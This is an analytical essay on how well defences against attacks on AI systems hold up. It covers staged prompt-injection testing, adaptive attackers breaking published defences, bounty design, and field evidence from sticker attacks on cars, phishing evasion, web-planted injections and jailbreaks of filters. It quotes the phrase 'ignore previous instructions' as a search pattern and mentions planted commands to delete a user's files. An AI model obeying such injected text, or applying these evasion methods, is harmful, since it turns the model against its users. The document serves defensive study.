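Testing starts with stored attacks because they take little effort to run. A pass shows that known attacks no longer work and that the latest update hasn't reopened an old weakness. It doesn't show that the defence achieved anything, because the model might have passed without it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried stored injections on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and none succeeded. An attacker that adapted its attempts then succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

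The next stage should use whole families of attack that the defender kept out of training, since a new example of a familiar attack is often little harder than an old one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, using GPT-Red, an attacker model it had trained to write prompt injections. The team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each field, such as web search, and the entire field of software work. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the best of them. Passing this stage shows that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks from a similar source, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that somebody else designs.

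Automated attackers that adapt come third. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender gives them a full description of the defence and lets them query the copy and revise their attempts. Having the description helped against MELON, a defence that reruns the assistant with a harmless request in place of the user's and flags any action that appears in both runs. An attacker that knew nothing about MELON beat it in 76% of cases, and one with a full description beat it in 95%.

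The same attacker should also try the undefended copy, because if it fails there too, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works. A defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score if attack success were the only measure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring how much ordinary work the system still completes, how often it asks the user to approve an action, and how much computing the defence adds.

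Testing by people paid to attack the copy comes last because it costs the most. A pass shows only that one group, with its particular skills, pay and time limit, found no successful attack, and someone else still might.

The same order of tests works for a controller. The defender replays stored disturbances, tries kinds that were not used in training, and trains new opponents against the finished policy. People can then control the disturbances, as volunteers with joysticks did in the ANYmal study. Before retraining on any attacks that succeeded, the defender should set some aside for the next test.

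### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. A defender who sees no success in 1,000 tries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For other numbers of tries, the limit is about 3/n.

A low rate per try gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each try has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

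1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, yet the system would still pass a test of 1,000 tries 37% of the time. Lowering the attacker's chance to 1% requires a success rate of about 0.001% per try, and confirming that rate takes about 300,000 tries without a success. Limiting the attacker's tries is much easier. If the provider blocks the attacker after ten tries, the chance of success falls from 63% to 1%, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

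The limit of 3/n also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In one set of Kurakin and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked the stronger Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios and failed in all of them within 150 queries each. Treating these 15,000 queries as independent tries gives an upper limit of 0.02% per query. When a second copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked instead, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within the same number of queries, a rate of roughly 0.09% per query, which is more than four times that limit.

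Real attempts aren't identical or independent, so the simple calculation can be wrong in either direction. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, reports on a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance and participants had spread their attempts evenly, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Participants' uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but an average as low as 0.5% can still include a few weak scenarios among many strong ones, so the defender should report each scenario separately.

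Attackers also learn from failure, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Against its own copy, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after 320. If every query had the same chance of success, it would have resisted in about 74% after 320. Some of that gap could be luck, since there were only 100 scenarios. In a direct comparison, Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker that revised its attempts one after another succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on separate attempts.

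### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose an attack to suit each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. StruQ failed in every case tested, and circuit breakers failed on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign in AgentDojo succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the 2% its developers had reported for stored attacks.

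The table gives some of the results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, where the adaptive attacker could send up to 800 queries. The median includes only scenarios where the attacker succeeded. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed when it was not under attack. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt for the model, and PIGuard is a filter.

| Model and defence | Success, stored attacks | Success, adaptive attacker | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
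|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, none | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once on each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

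### Why the defences failed, and how much it matters

Nasr and colleagues blame the habit of training on fixed attacks, which had already failed to protect image classifiers.

Two studies from 2026 support this explanation. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against an attacker that learned alongside them were more robust than defenders trained against a frozen attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences on a small open model. Averaged across defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with stored attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The paper attributes part of the weakness to training examples that cover too few strategies.

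The explanation fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign well, but it doesn't cover every defence that failed. Circuit-breaker training uses harmful text and no jailbreaks, so it could not have overfitted to particular jailbreaks. Another failed defence, Data Sentinel, used a detector trained with a min-max objective like the one for image classifiers. Searching for attacks during training evidently isn't enough if the search is too narrow.

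Testing against attackers with unlimited resources may exaggerate the ordinary risk. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, and they gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would rarely see. Attackers who can't practise on the target are also at a real disadvantage. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that injections developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. But anyone with an account can practise on a public product, and the medians in the table range from 13 to 82 queries, which is far from unlimited. The people in the competition also had limited information, and together they still broke every scenario.

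The other common reply is that even a partial defence makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks, but judging by their figures, the extra effort is usually small. Retraining Llama as Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, and Spotlighting raised Gemini's from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised Gemini's median to 46 and withstood attack in 29% of scenarios, but the assistant then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Another 23 queries are little extra work for an attacker unless somebody is watching and blocks the account in the meantime. A partial defence is therefore much more useful with monitoring, and least useful on a model that attackers can download and practise on in private.

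### Retests in 2026

Kurakin and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2025 test, using the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's surrounding defences switched on and succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence had failed in all 80, half of them within 13 queries. On these scenarios, a product in use had become much harder to attack. The attackers differed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

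The same paper also shows how much of this progress depends on the test. Models may have been resisting injections partly because the injected requests looked harmful, so the paper adds 100 new scenarios in which the injected request is harmless but unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. It also uses a stronger attacker, a team of 16 AI agents that share notes. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted for 150 queries, without surrounding defences.

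| Defending model | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash did well on the old scenarios and badly on the new ones. The harmless goals, the missing outer defences, the larger number of queries and the stronger attacker could all have contributed, but the experiments don't separate their effects. The newest Gemini model is far more robust than its predecessors, while the open-weight models have hardly any resistance. Every model did worse against the strongest attacker than against the weaker ones, so robustness measured today may not last as attackers improve.

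OpenAI's results also show progress. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on the public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's success rate in the same kind of exercise was below 4%, and stored attacks from the human competitors no longer worked. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this was partly a test against an attacker it had already faced in training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considered. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

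The trend is less clear in public competitions. In the spring of 2025, participants in the contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and over 3% succeeded. Late that year, in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and again about 3% succeeded. In most scenarios in the later contest, an attack counted only if the assistant also hid what it had done from the user, so the similar rates don't mean the models were equally robust. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. Kurakin and colleagues report that by the autumn of 2026, attacks carried over from this contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent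 Gemini models and some Claude models.

The gap between stored and adaptive attacks has therefore narrowed for the best closed models, but much less for open ones. Some defences avoid the problem by not relying on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which inspected each answer before it reached the user, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the defender knows exactly what must not get out, which is seldom true of harmful advice.

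### Designing a bounty

Competitions remain useful because real attackers keep tailoring their techniques to particular defences, which a fixed benchmark can't do, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A competition's rules heavily affect what it measures.

The organizer first has to decide how much to tell participants. Dziemian and colleagues showed them the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, but gave each model a random false name so that its reputation would not influence their choices. Nasr and colleagues also hid the models' names and didn't say whether a defence was present. Hiding this information helps organizers compare models. For companies testing their own systems, Nasr and colleagues recommend telling participants about every defence, because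 a determined attacker may eventually discover the defences anyway.

The definition of success should follow from the threat model, as it did when Anthropic required a universal jailbreak. For an assistant that takes actions, a program can check whether the forbidden action happened. Dziemian and colleagues usually added a language model that scored whether the assistant's final answer concealed the attack. Attackers can manipulate such graders too, and even program checks are sometimes wrong. Nasr and colleagues had people rule on appeals.

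The organizer should record every try, including those that participants never submit for judging. Dziemian and colleagues let people experiment freely and submit only their promising attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so counting only submissions makes the success rate four times as high. Even rates calculated the same way can be hard to compare, because the mix of participants changes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, 9.3% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% beat it with a filter added. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More probably, different people attacked the two versions, or some of them reused an attack that worked. The owner can learn more from the number of tries before the first success in each scenario.

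Prizes also affect what people look for. Nasr and colleagues deducted points for long attacks to encourage innovation, and the bounty site Huntr ranks shorter attacks higher, but such rules may instead lead people to trim an attack they already have. Gray Swan, which hosted both large public contests, instead adds new targets every week in *Agent Red Teaming*. The size of the prizes matters too. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, puts the bounties in the spring 2025 contest at $171,000 for 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each. Somebody who could sell or use a serious attack would have little financial reason to enter. Prize pools are growing, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026.

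Keeping the findings from leaking is hardest when the target is a very robust model. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, while none of the sampled attacks that beat the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues therefore withheld most of the attacks when they published their testing software, releasing only 95 against Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. Huntr gives every session a different secret to extract, which stops participants from copying one another's answers, though they can still share the attack itself. Whatever the rules, several hundred people will still know what they found, so the owner needs to be ready to fix the live system soon after the contest begins.

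## How defences built offline fare against attackers in the field

Unlike entrants in a red-teaming competition, who accept its target, rules and deadline, real attackers choose their own targets and may not attack an AI system at all. Only evidence from the field, meaning systems in ordinary use, can show whether offline tests predicted what real attackers do.

Researchers can show that an attack works by trying it on a commercial product, but only records of criminals and other hostile users show how often it is tried in practice, and such records are scarce. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

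### Road signs on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues measured how well published sticker attacks work on cars that people can buy. They reproduced three methods of hiding a road sign, each of which had worked in physical tests on models other than the one its designers used. They designed stickers against two public models and drove four popular cars, from model years 2023 and 2024, past the altered signs. One car recognized stop signs, two recognized speed-limit signs and one recognized both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model. They tested each combination three times.

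In the original papers, the three methods fooled unfamiliar research models 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, 28 combinations failed every time and two succeeded every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The methods also ranked differently on the cars than in the papers. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, reliably hid the stop sign from one of them.

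Part of the reason is that most of the cars store a sign once they detect it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work every time, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the camera has five separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack works 80% of the time at each. A sticker then hides a real sign with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while a poster fakes one more than 99.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues included this storage in their calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The success rate of one fake-sign attack rose from below 70% to 98.2%. The usual offline measure had therefore overstated the danger of hiding attacks and understated that of fake signs, although the team did not test fake signs on the cars.

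Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that recognized only stop signs showed no such memory and still resisted all six stickers. The car that failed twice had one. Differences between the manufacturers' models probably matter too, but those models are secret.

These tests were run in bright sunshine at 5 mph, and the team did not adapt its stickers to the cars. An attacker who owned the same car could keep trying until something worked. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an earlier team reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Researchers carried out all of these attacks, so the 6.67% success rate does not estimate how often drivers face such an attack. Nobody appears to have counted criminal attacks on road-sign readers.

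### Phishing pages in real traffic

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and criminals produce so many that field evidence is plentiful. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained a security company's logs for July 2022. The company's detector used several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and general appearance, and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these cases until they had found 100 pages that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

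The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On 13 pages, there was no logo. None of these tricks requires a gradient, though Apruzzese and colleagues admit that nobody can prove how an image was made without asking the attacker. Their sample also leaves out the most successful pages, because a page that the detector confidently accepted never reached an analyst.

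A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested seven research detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages. The team retrained the detectors so that they all covered the same brands. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the curated collections the developers had used. The team then examined 6,000 pages that the detectors had missed. Many of the pages that Phishpedia missed, which it checks by comparing the logo on a page with a stored list, had outdated logos, altered backgrounds or no logo.

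About a quarter of Phishpedia's misses, however, looked much like the genuine site. In most of those that Ji and colleagues examined further, the logo's similarity score was just below the detection threshold, which they see as a possible sign of deliberate tuning. Ordinary differences between versions of a logo could have the same effect, so the evidence doesn't show whether criminals are using gradient-based attacks.

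The team also altered logos itself, which allows a direct comparison between the attack researchers usually train on and the tricks criminals use. The table shows how often Phishpedia detected pages with imitation web addresses.

| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Projected gradient descent on the pixels | 58.3% |
| Upper and lower case switched | 35.6% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
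| New colours | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% |

Testing only the pixel attack would have revealed a modest weakness but missed a severe one. Removing the logo may make a page less convincing to victims, so the attack that best evades the detector is not always the most profitable.

The most useful repair Ji and colleagues found was to add 103 images, mostly recent versions of known logos, to a reference list of 3,064. This raised Phishpedia's detection rate for brands on the list from 74.5% to 88.0%.

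Their pages came from reports to an industry clearing house, and 61.1% of the reported addresses no longer worked when the crawler tried them. The count therefore over-represents pages that somebody noticed and that stayed online long enough to be copied.

### Email and malware that got through

Criminals can also avoid the image classifier altogether. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied emails that had passed every automatic filter at five companies. Over ten months, analysts confirmed 1,551 malicious messages from employees' reports.

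Some messages contained a QR code, which moves the victim from a monitored office computer to a personal phone. Others linked to pages that showed harmless content to automatic scanners and the fake login form only to people. Robustness to altered logos does not help when these tactics keep the logo from reaching the scanner. Many of the attackers had also registered their web domains weeks in advance, because security products treat new domains as suspicious.

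The five companies receive over 60 million emails a month and deliver 83% of them, so the confirmed messages amount to about three per million delivered. This is a minimum because Boulila and colleagues could count only the messages employees recognized and reported.

With malware, success against a research model is a poor guide to success against commercial products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), researchers generated altered malware and submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that ran files through 70 antivirus engines at the time. Most of the ten leading products resisted, but some of the others let many of the files through fairly consistently.

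Evidence from real criminals' malware is harder to interpret. *EMBER2024* (2025) includes 6,315 malicious files, collected over 64 weeks, that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. Criminals may have altered the files to fool machine learning, or the files may have been too new for anyone to recognize. The collection also excludes any malware that the products still miss, because nobody has labelled it as malicious.

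### Instructions planted on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common prompt injections are on the open web by searching 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and checking the matches by hand. It found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Searches through two other services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

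Few of these injections resemble the attacks in red-teaming tests. Just 54 templates account for 95% of them, and the most common is an instruction to return random numbers. Some promote a business, while others are meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to reveal that a visitor is a bot. The site's own operator had planted about four-fifths of the injections found in the main search. The injections also change slowly, whereas an adaptive attacker would have revised text that didn't work. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

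Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary of each page. Small open models obeyed the injection in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%, or five trials out of 800. Models obeyed much more often when given plain text, which doesn't show that an instruction was invisible on the original page. In that format, small models obeyed 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. Some of the low rates on longer formats are misleading because the page was too long for the model, which produced no usable summary.

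Adaptive attackers do much better. The strongest one tested by Kurakin and colleagues beat even Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios. The two results are compatible because the first measures attacks that website owners have casually left on their pages, while the second measures what a capable attacker can achieve with practice. Summarizing a page safely is also easier than acting on it safely with access to someone's email.

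Google reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from its own search for injections on the public web. Most were pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations or requests for AI to stay away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data. Some told an assistant to delete every file on the user's machine, which would matter most for coding agents that can run commands, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. The number of malicious injections still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

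The security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But it found the same templates on several unrelated domains, which it took as a sign of organized tools.

All of these searches miss some injections. The ones by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues rely on known phrases and largely miss social media and pages behind a login. They would also miss a site that shows its injection only to AI agents. They don't cover private emails and shared documents, where a targeted attack on an office assistant would probably arrive. There appears to be no public count of how often injections have hijacked browsing or coding agents in use, so nobody outside the companies can compare the hardened agents' test scores with their record in the field.

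### Jailbreak filters after release

Almost all of the public record on Anthropic's filters comes from people who had permission to attack them. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the four winners of the February 2025 public demonstration shared $55,000, and that two of them needed several jailbreaks to pass.

On 9 February, after someone had passed every level of the test, Anthropic's Jan Leike posted that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025), but the final results included one.

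Outside testers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have since found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's filters and the filter that OpenAI placed on messages to GPT-5. Anthropic could not have predicted this from its synthetic test, because the test measured only the average success of attacks written in advance.

No one knows how often malicious users have succeeded. A provider can count the conversations its filter blocks, but that count misses jailbreaks that get past the filter. The refusal rate Anthropic publishes for real traffic contains no information about attacks that got through.

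### The four cases compared

| Case | Offline figure | Field figure | Who counted | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Stickers fooled unfamiliar research models 51.6% of the time | 6.67% success on four commercial cars | Wang and colleagues, who made the attacks | All criminal attacks |
| Phishing pages | Detectors' published results on curated pages | 20.7% worse on real phishing pages | Ji and colleagues, from industry reports | Pages that nobody reported or that soon disappeared |
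| Web agents | Adaptive attacker beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios | Closed models obeyed real web injections in 0.6% of trials; no count of hijacked agents | Khodayari and colleagues | Private messages, pages behind a login, disguised injections |
| Jailbreak filters | 4.4% of synthetic attacks succeeded | Universal jailbreaks by outside testers; no count of malicious successes | HackerOne and UK AISI | Malicious users who got through unnoticed |

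Offline tests overstated some dangers and understated others. The sticker papers overstated the danger to commercial cars because they tested only parts of a system and used a measure that ignored what the rest of the system does. Adaptive tests of agents are far harsher than anything yet found on the open web. Phishing detectors and jailbreak filters looked safer offline than they proved to be, because criminals and outside testers used methods missing from the original tests.

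### Why a low count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded successes is roughly

N × p × d,

where N is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed and d the share of successes that somebody notices and records. With d = 10%, ten recorded incidents could mean 10,000 attempts against a strong defence that fails 1% of the time. They could equally mean 200 attempts against a weak one that fails half the time. The count alone cannot distinguish the two.

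The value of d is usually unknown, and it tends to be lowest for the attacks that matter most. A phishing email good enough to fool both the filter and the employee goes unrecorded. If attackers get better at hiding, the number of recorded attacks can fall while the damage rises.

N depends on whether an attack is worth the effort. Google points out that injections used to be difficult, and even when one worked, AI systems often could not carry out the malicious instruction reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Low numbers from 2025 may therefore reflect attackers' lack of interest more than a strong defence, and they are a poor forecast for an agent that can spend money.

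Attackers also prefer the easiest route, which affects how many attacks are recorded and what kind. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to compute gradients. A lack of gradient attacks in the logs is therefore not evidence that a defence against them works, or that attackers would still avoid them if the easier routes were closed.

An offline test that measures effort in queries makes it hard to identify an attacker's easiest route. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which contestants modified ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but was still working on the last of the competition's 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The rules rewarded saving queries, but a criminal would probably rather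 save time.

The contestants also received a score after every query. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier examines the content. A spammer who is stopped usually can't tell which check stopped them, and rapid automated queries trigger the automation check. Testing against an offline attacker with unlimited scored attempts therefore overstates the danger to a system like this. It overstates the danger less for a public chat model, because the attacker can read the answer and judge at once whether the attempt worked.

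### Where robustness has carried over

Gmail is the clearest case of synthetic perturbations helping against real spammers. Google (2023) replaced the part of its spam classifier that converts text into numbers with RETVec. The Hacker News' *Google Unveils RETVec* (2023) reports that RETVec's developers trained it to withstand inserted and deleted characters, typos and look-alike letters. Spammers have used such tricks for years. With RETVec, spam detection improved by 38% over the previous version, and false alarms fell by 19.4%.

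Real spammers sent these messages, and Google tested the component for about a year, which gave the spammers time to react. But Google measured the result itself, and its count would miss any spam that neither the filter nor the users recognized. RETVec also differs from the old component in ways other than its resistance to altered characters, so robustness may not account for all of the 38%.

Together with the other cases, this suggests some conditions under which offline results have held up, at least in part:

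- The artificial changes imitated tricks that attackers already used, as with RETVec. The botnet detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened is a weaker example, because no criminals took part in the test.
- The defender kept the system's knowledge up to date, as when new logos improved Phishpedia.
- The attacker could not practise on the target. Most stickers designed on public models failed on the cars.
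- The attacks were generic. Closed models ignored nearly all the stock injections that website owners had planted.

A defender can choose realistic perturbations and keep a list of logos up to date, but an attacker can still buy the car and practise on it.

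## Collecting attacks from the live system: what it adds and what it risks

Real attackers' tricks, like the altered logos that got past Phishpedia, appear in the live system. A defender can collect them by attacking the system while people depend on it, inviting users to attack it, or recording the attacks that arrive anyway.

Provoking an attack creates a new danger. Inviting attacks does too, and it also lets strangers choose the timing and method and learn from what they try. Recording attacks that would have happened anyway adds no new ones, but it lets attackers write part of the training data. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 invited attacks, but it was fairly safe because nobody relied on that guarded version of Claude for their work.

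### What human attackers add to the training data

Two controlled studies measured how much a model gains from training on examples that paid workers wrote to defeat it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, studied models that pick out the answer to a question from a short passage. They randomly assigned 741 people to three groups and had them write questions about 10,000 Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a language model called BERT, another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions without seeing any model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

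To make the comparison fair, the team matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one training set got those three, another got three questions picked at random from the same group's work, and a third got three ordinary questions. Each set contained about 11,300 questions. The team then added each set to 23,100 existing questions and trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on each combination. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged here from the published results.

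| Training data | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Plus a random sample of the adversarial group's questions | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Plus only the questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Adversarial questions raised scores on adversarial tests by about ten points, and ordinary questions raised them by only two. On the other tests, adversarial questions gave almost no benefit, and the set containing only successful attacks clearly lowered scores. When the team trained BERT on the new questions alone, ordinary questions led to significantly better scores than adversarial ones on nine of the 12 outside tests, by more than ten points on six. DROP, one test on which adversarial questions often helped, was itself written to defeat a model.

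The bonus explains part of this. In the data held back for checking, the ordinary set had 148 questions beginning with "when" and 220 beginning with "who", while the set that fooled BERT had 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so the workers asked about them less often, and a model trained on their questions had fewer examples to learn from. A defender who saves only the successful attacks on a live system selects data in the same way. The table suggests keeping the failed attempts too, because the random sample gave the same protection without the damage.

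Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round, against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds to find out whether continuing for longer would help. The models had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. To keep the cost down, the team used only ten paragraphs, and collected 550 sentences per round from each of three groups of workers. The first group saw no model, the second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and the third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels. The final test set had about 1,000 sentences, written by researchers who were not trying to fool any particular model.

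For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences produced the best model. Their benefit then levelled off, while adversarial sentences kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial sentences aimed at a changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Training against a fixed target gave a smaller gain, which matches what OpenAI's GPT-Red team later found with machine attackers.

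Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial sentences better value in the long run. Their accuracy advantage shrank when the sentences were used to train a newer model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with sentences written against a model that was updated between rounds and 83.1% with ordinary ones. On two outside test sets, none of the three collections helped. Running many rounds therefore overcame the weakness that Kaushik and colleagues had found, but only for new sentences about the same ten paragraphs.

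Both teams worked with research models that nobody depended on. The gains came from human ingenuity and frequent updates, and a defender can get both using a copy of the system, for example through a bounty. Neither study tests whether attacks by criminals make better training data than attacks by people paid a few cents extra. The best argument for collecting attacks from the live system is that it shows which attacks people choose when a real reward is at stake, and how often they try them.

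### Physical harm

If an attack on a moving car works, the car does something dangerous before anyone can record the attack. A safety driver offers limited protection. If the driver needs one second to notice that the car has misread a sign and take over, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 metres in that time, and the drivers behind it get no warning.

In 2015, two security researchers remotely cut the power to a Jeep on a motorway near St. Louis while a journalist from *Wired* was driving it in traffic. Nobody was hurt, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers could have proved the flaw just as well on a closed track. The attack exploited ordinary software flaws rather than a learned model, but testing attacks on a deployed model carries the same danger.

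Training on such attacks would be worse than a single demonstration, because training needs many failures, and even SAFER's runs without attacks produced some safety violations.

### Users who set out to corrupt the system

A system that learns from its users also learns from hostile ones. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversation, on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft withdrew it, saying that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. Some of the worst posts were text that users had typed and told Tay to repeat. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast hostile users target a system that learns in public, but weaker evidence of how much they changed the model itself.

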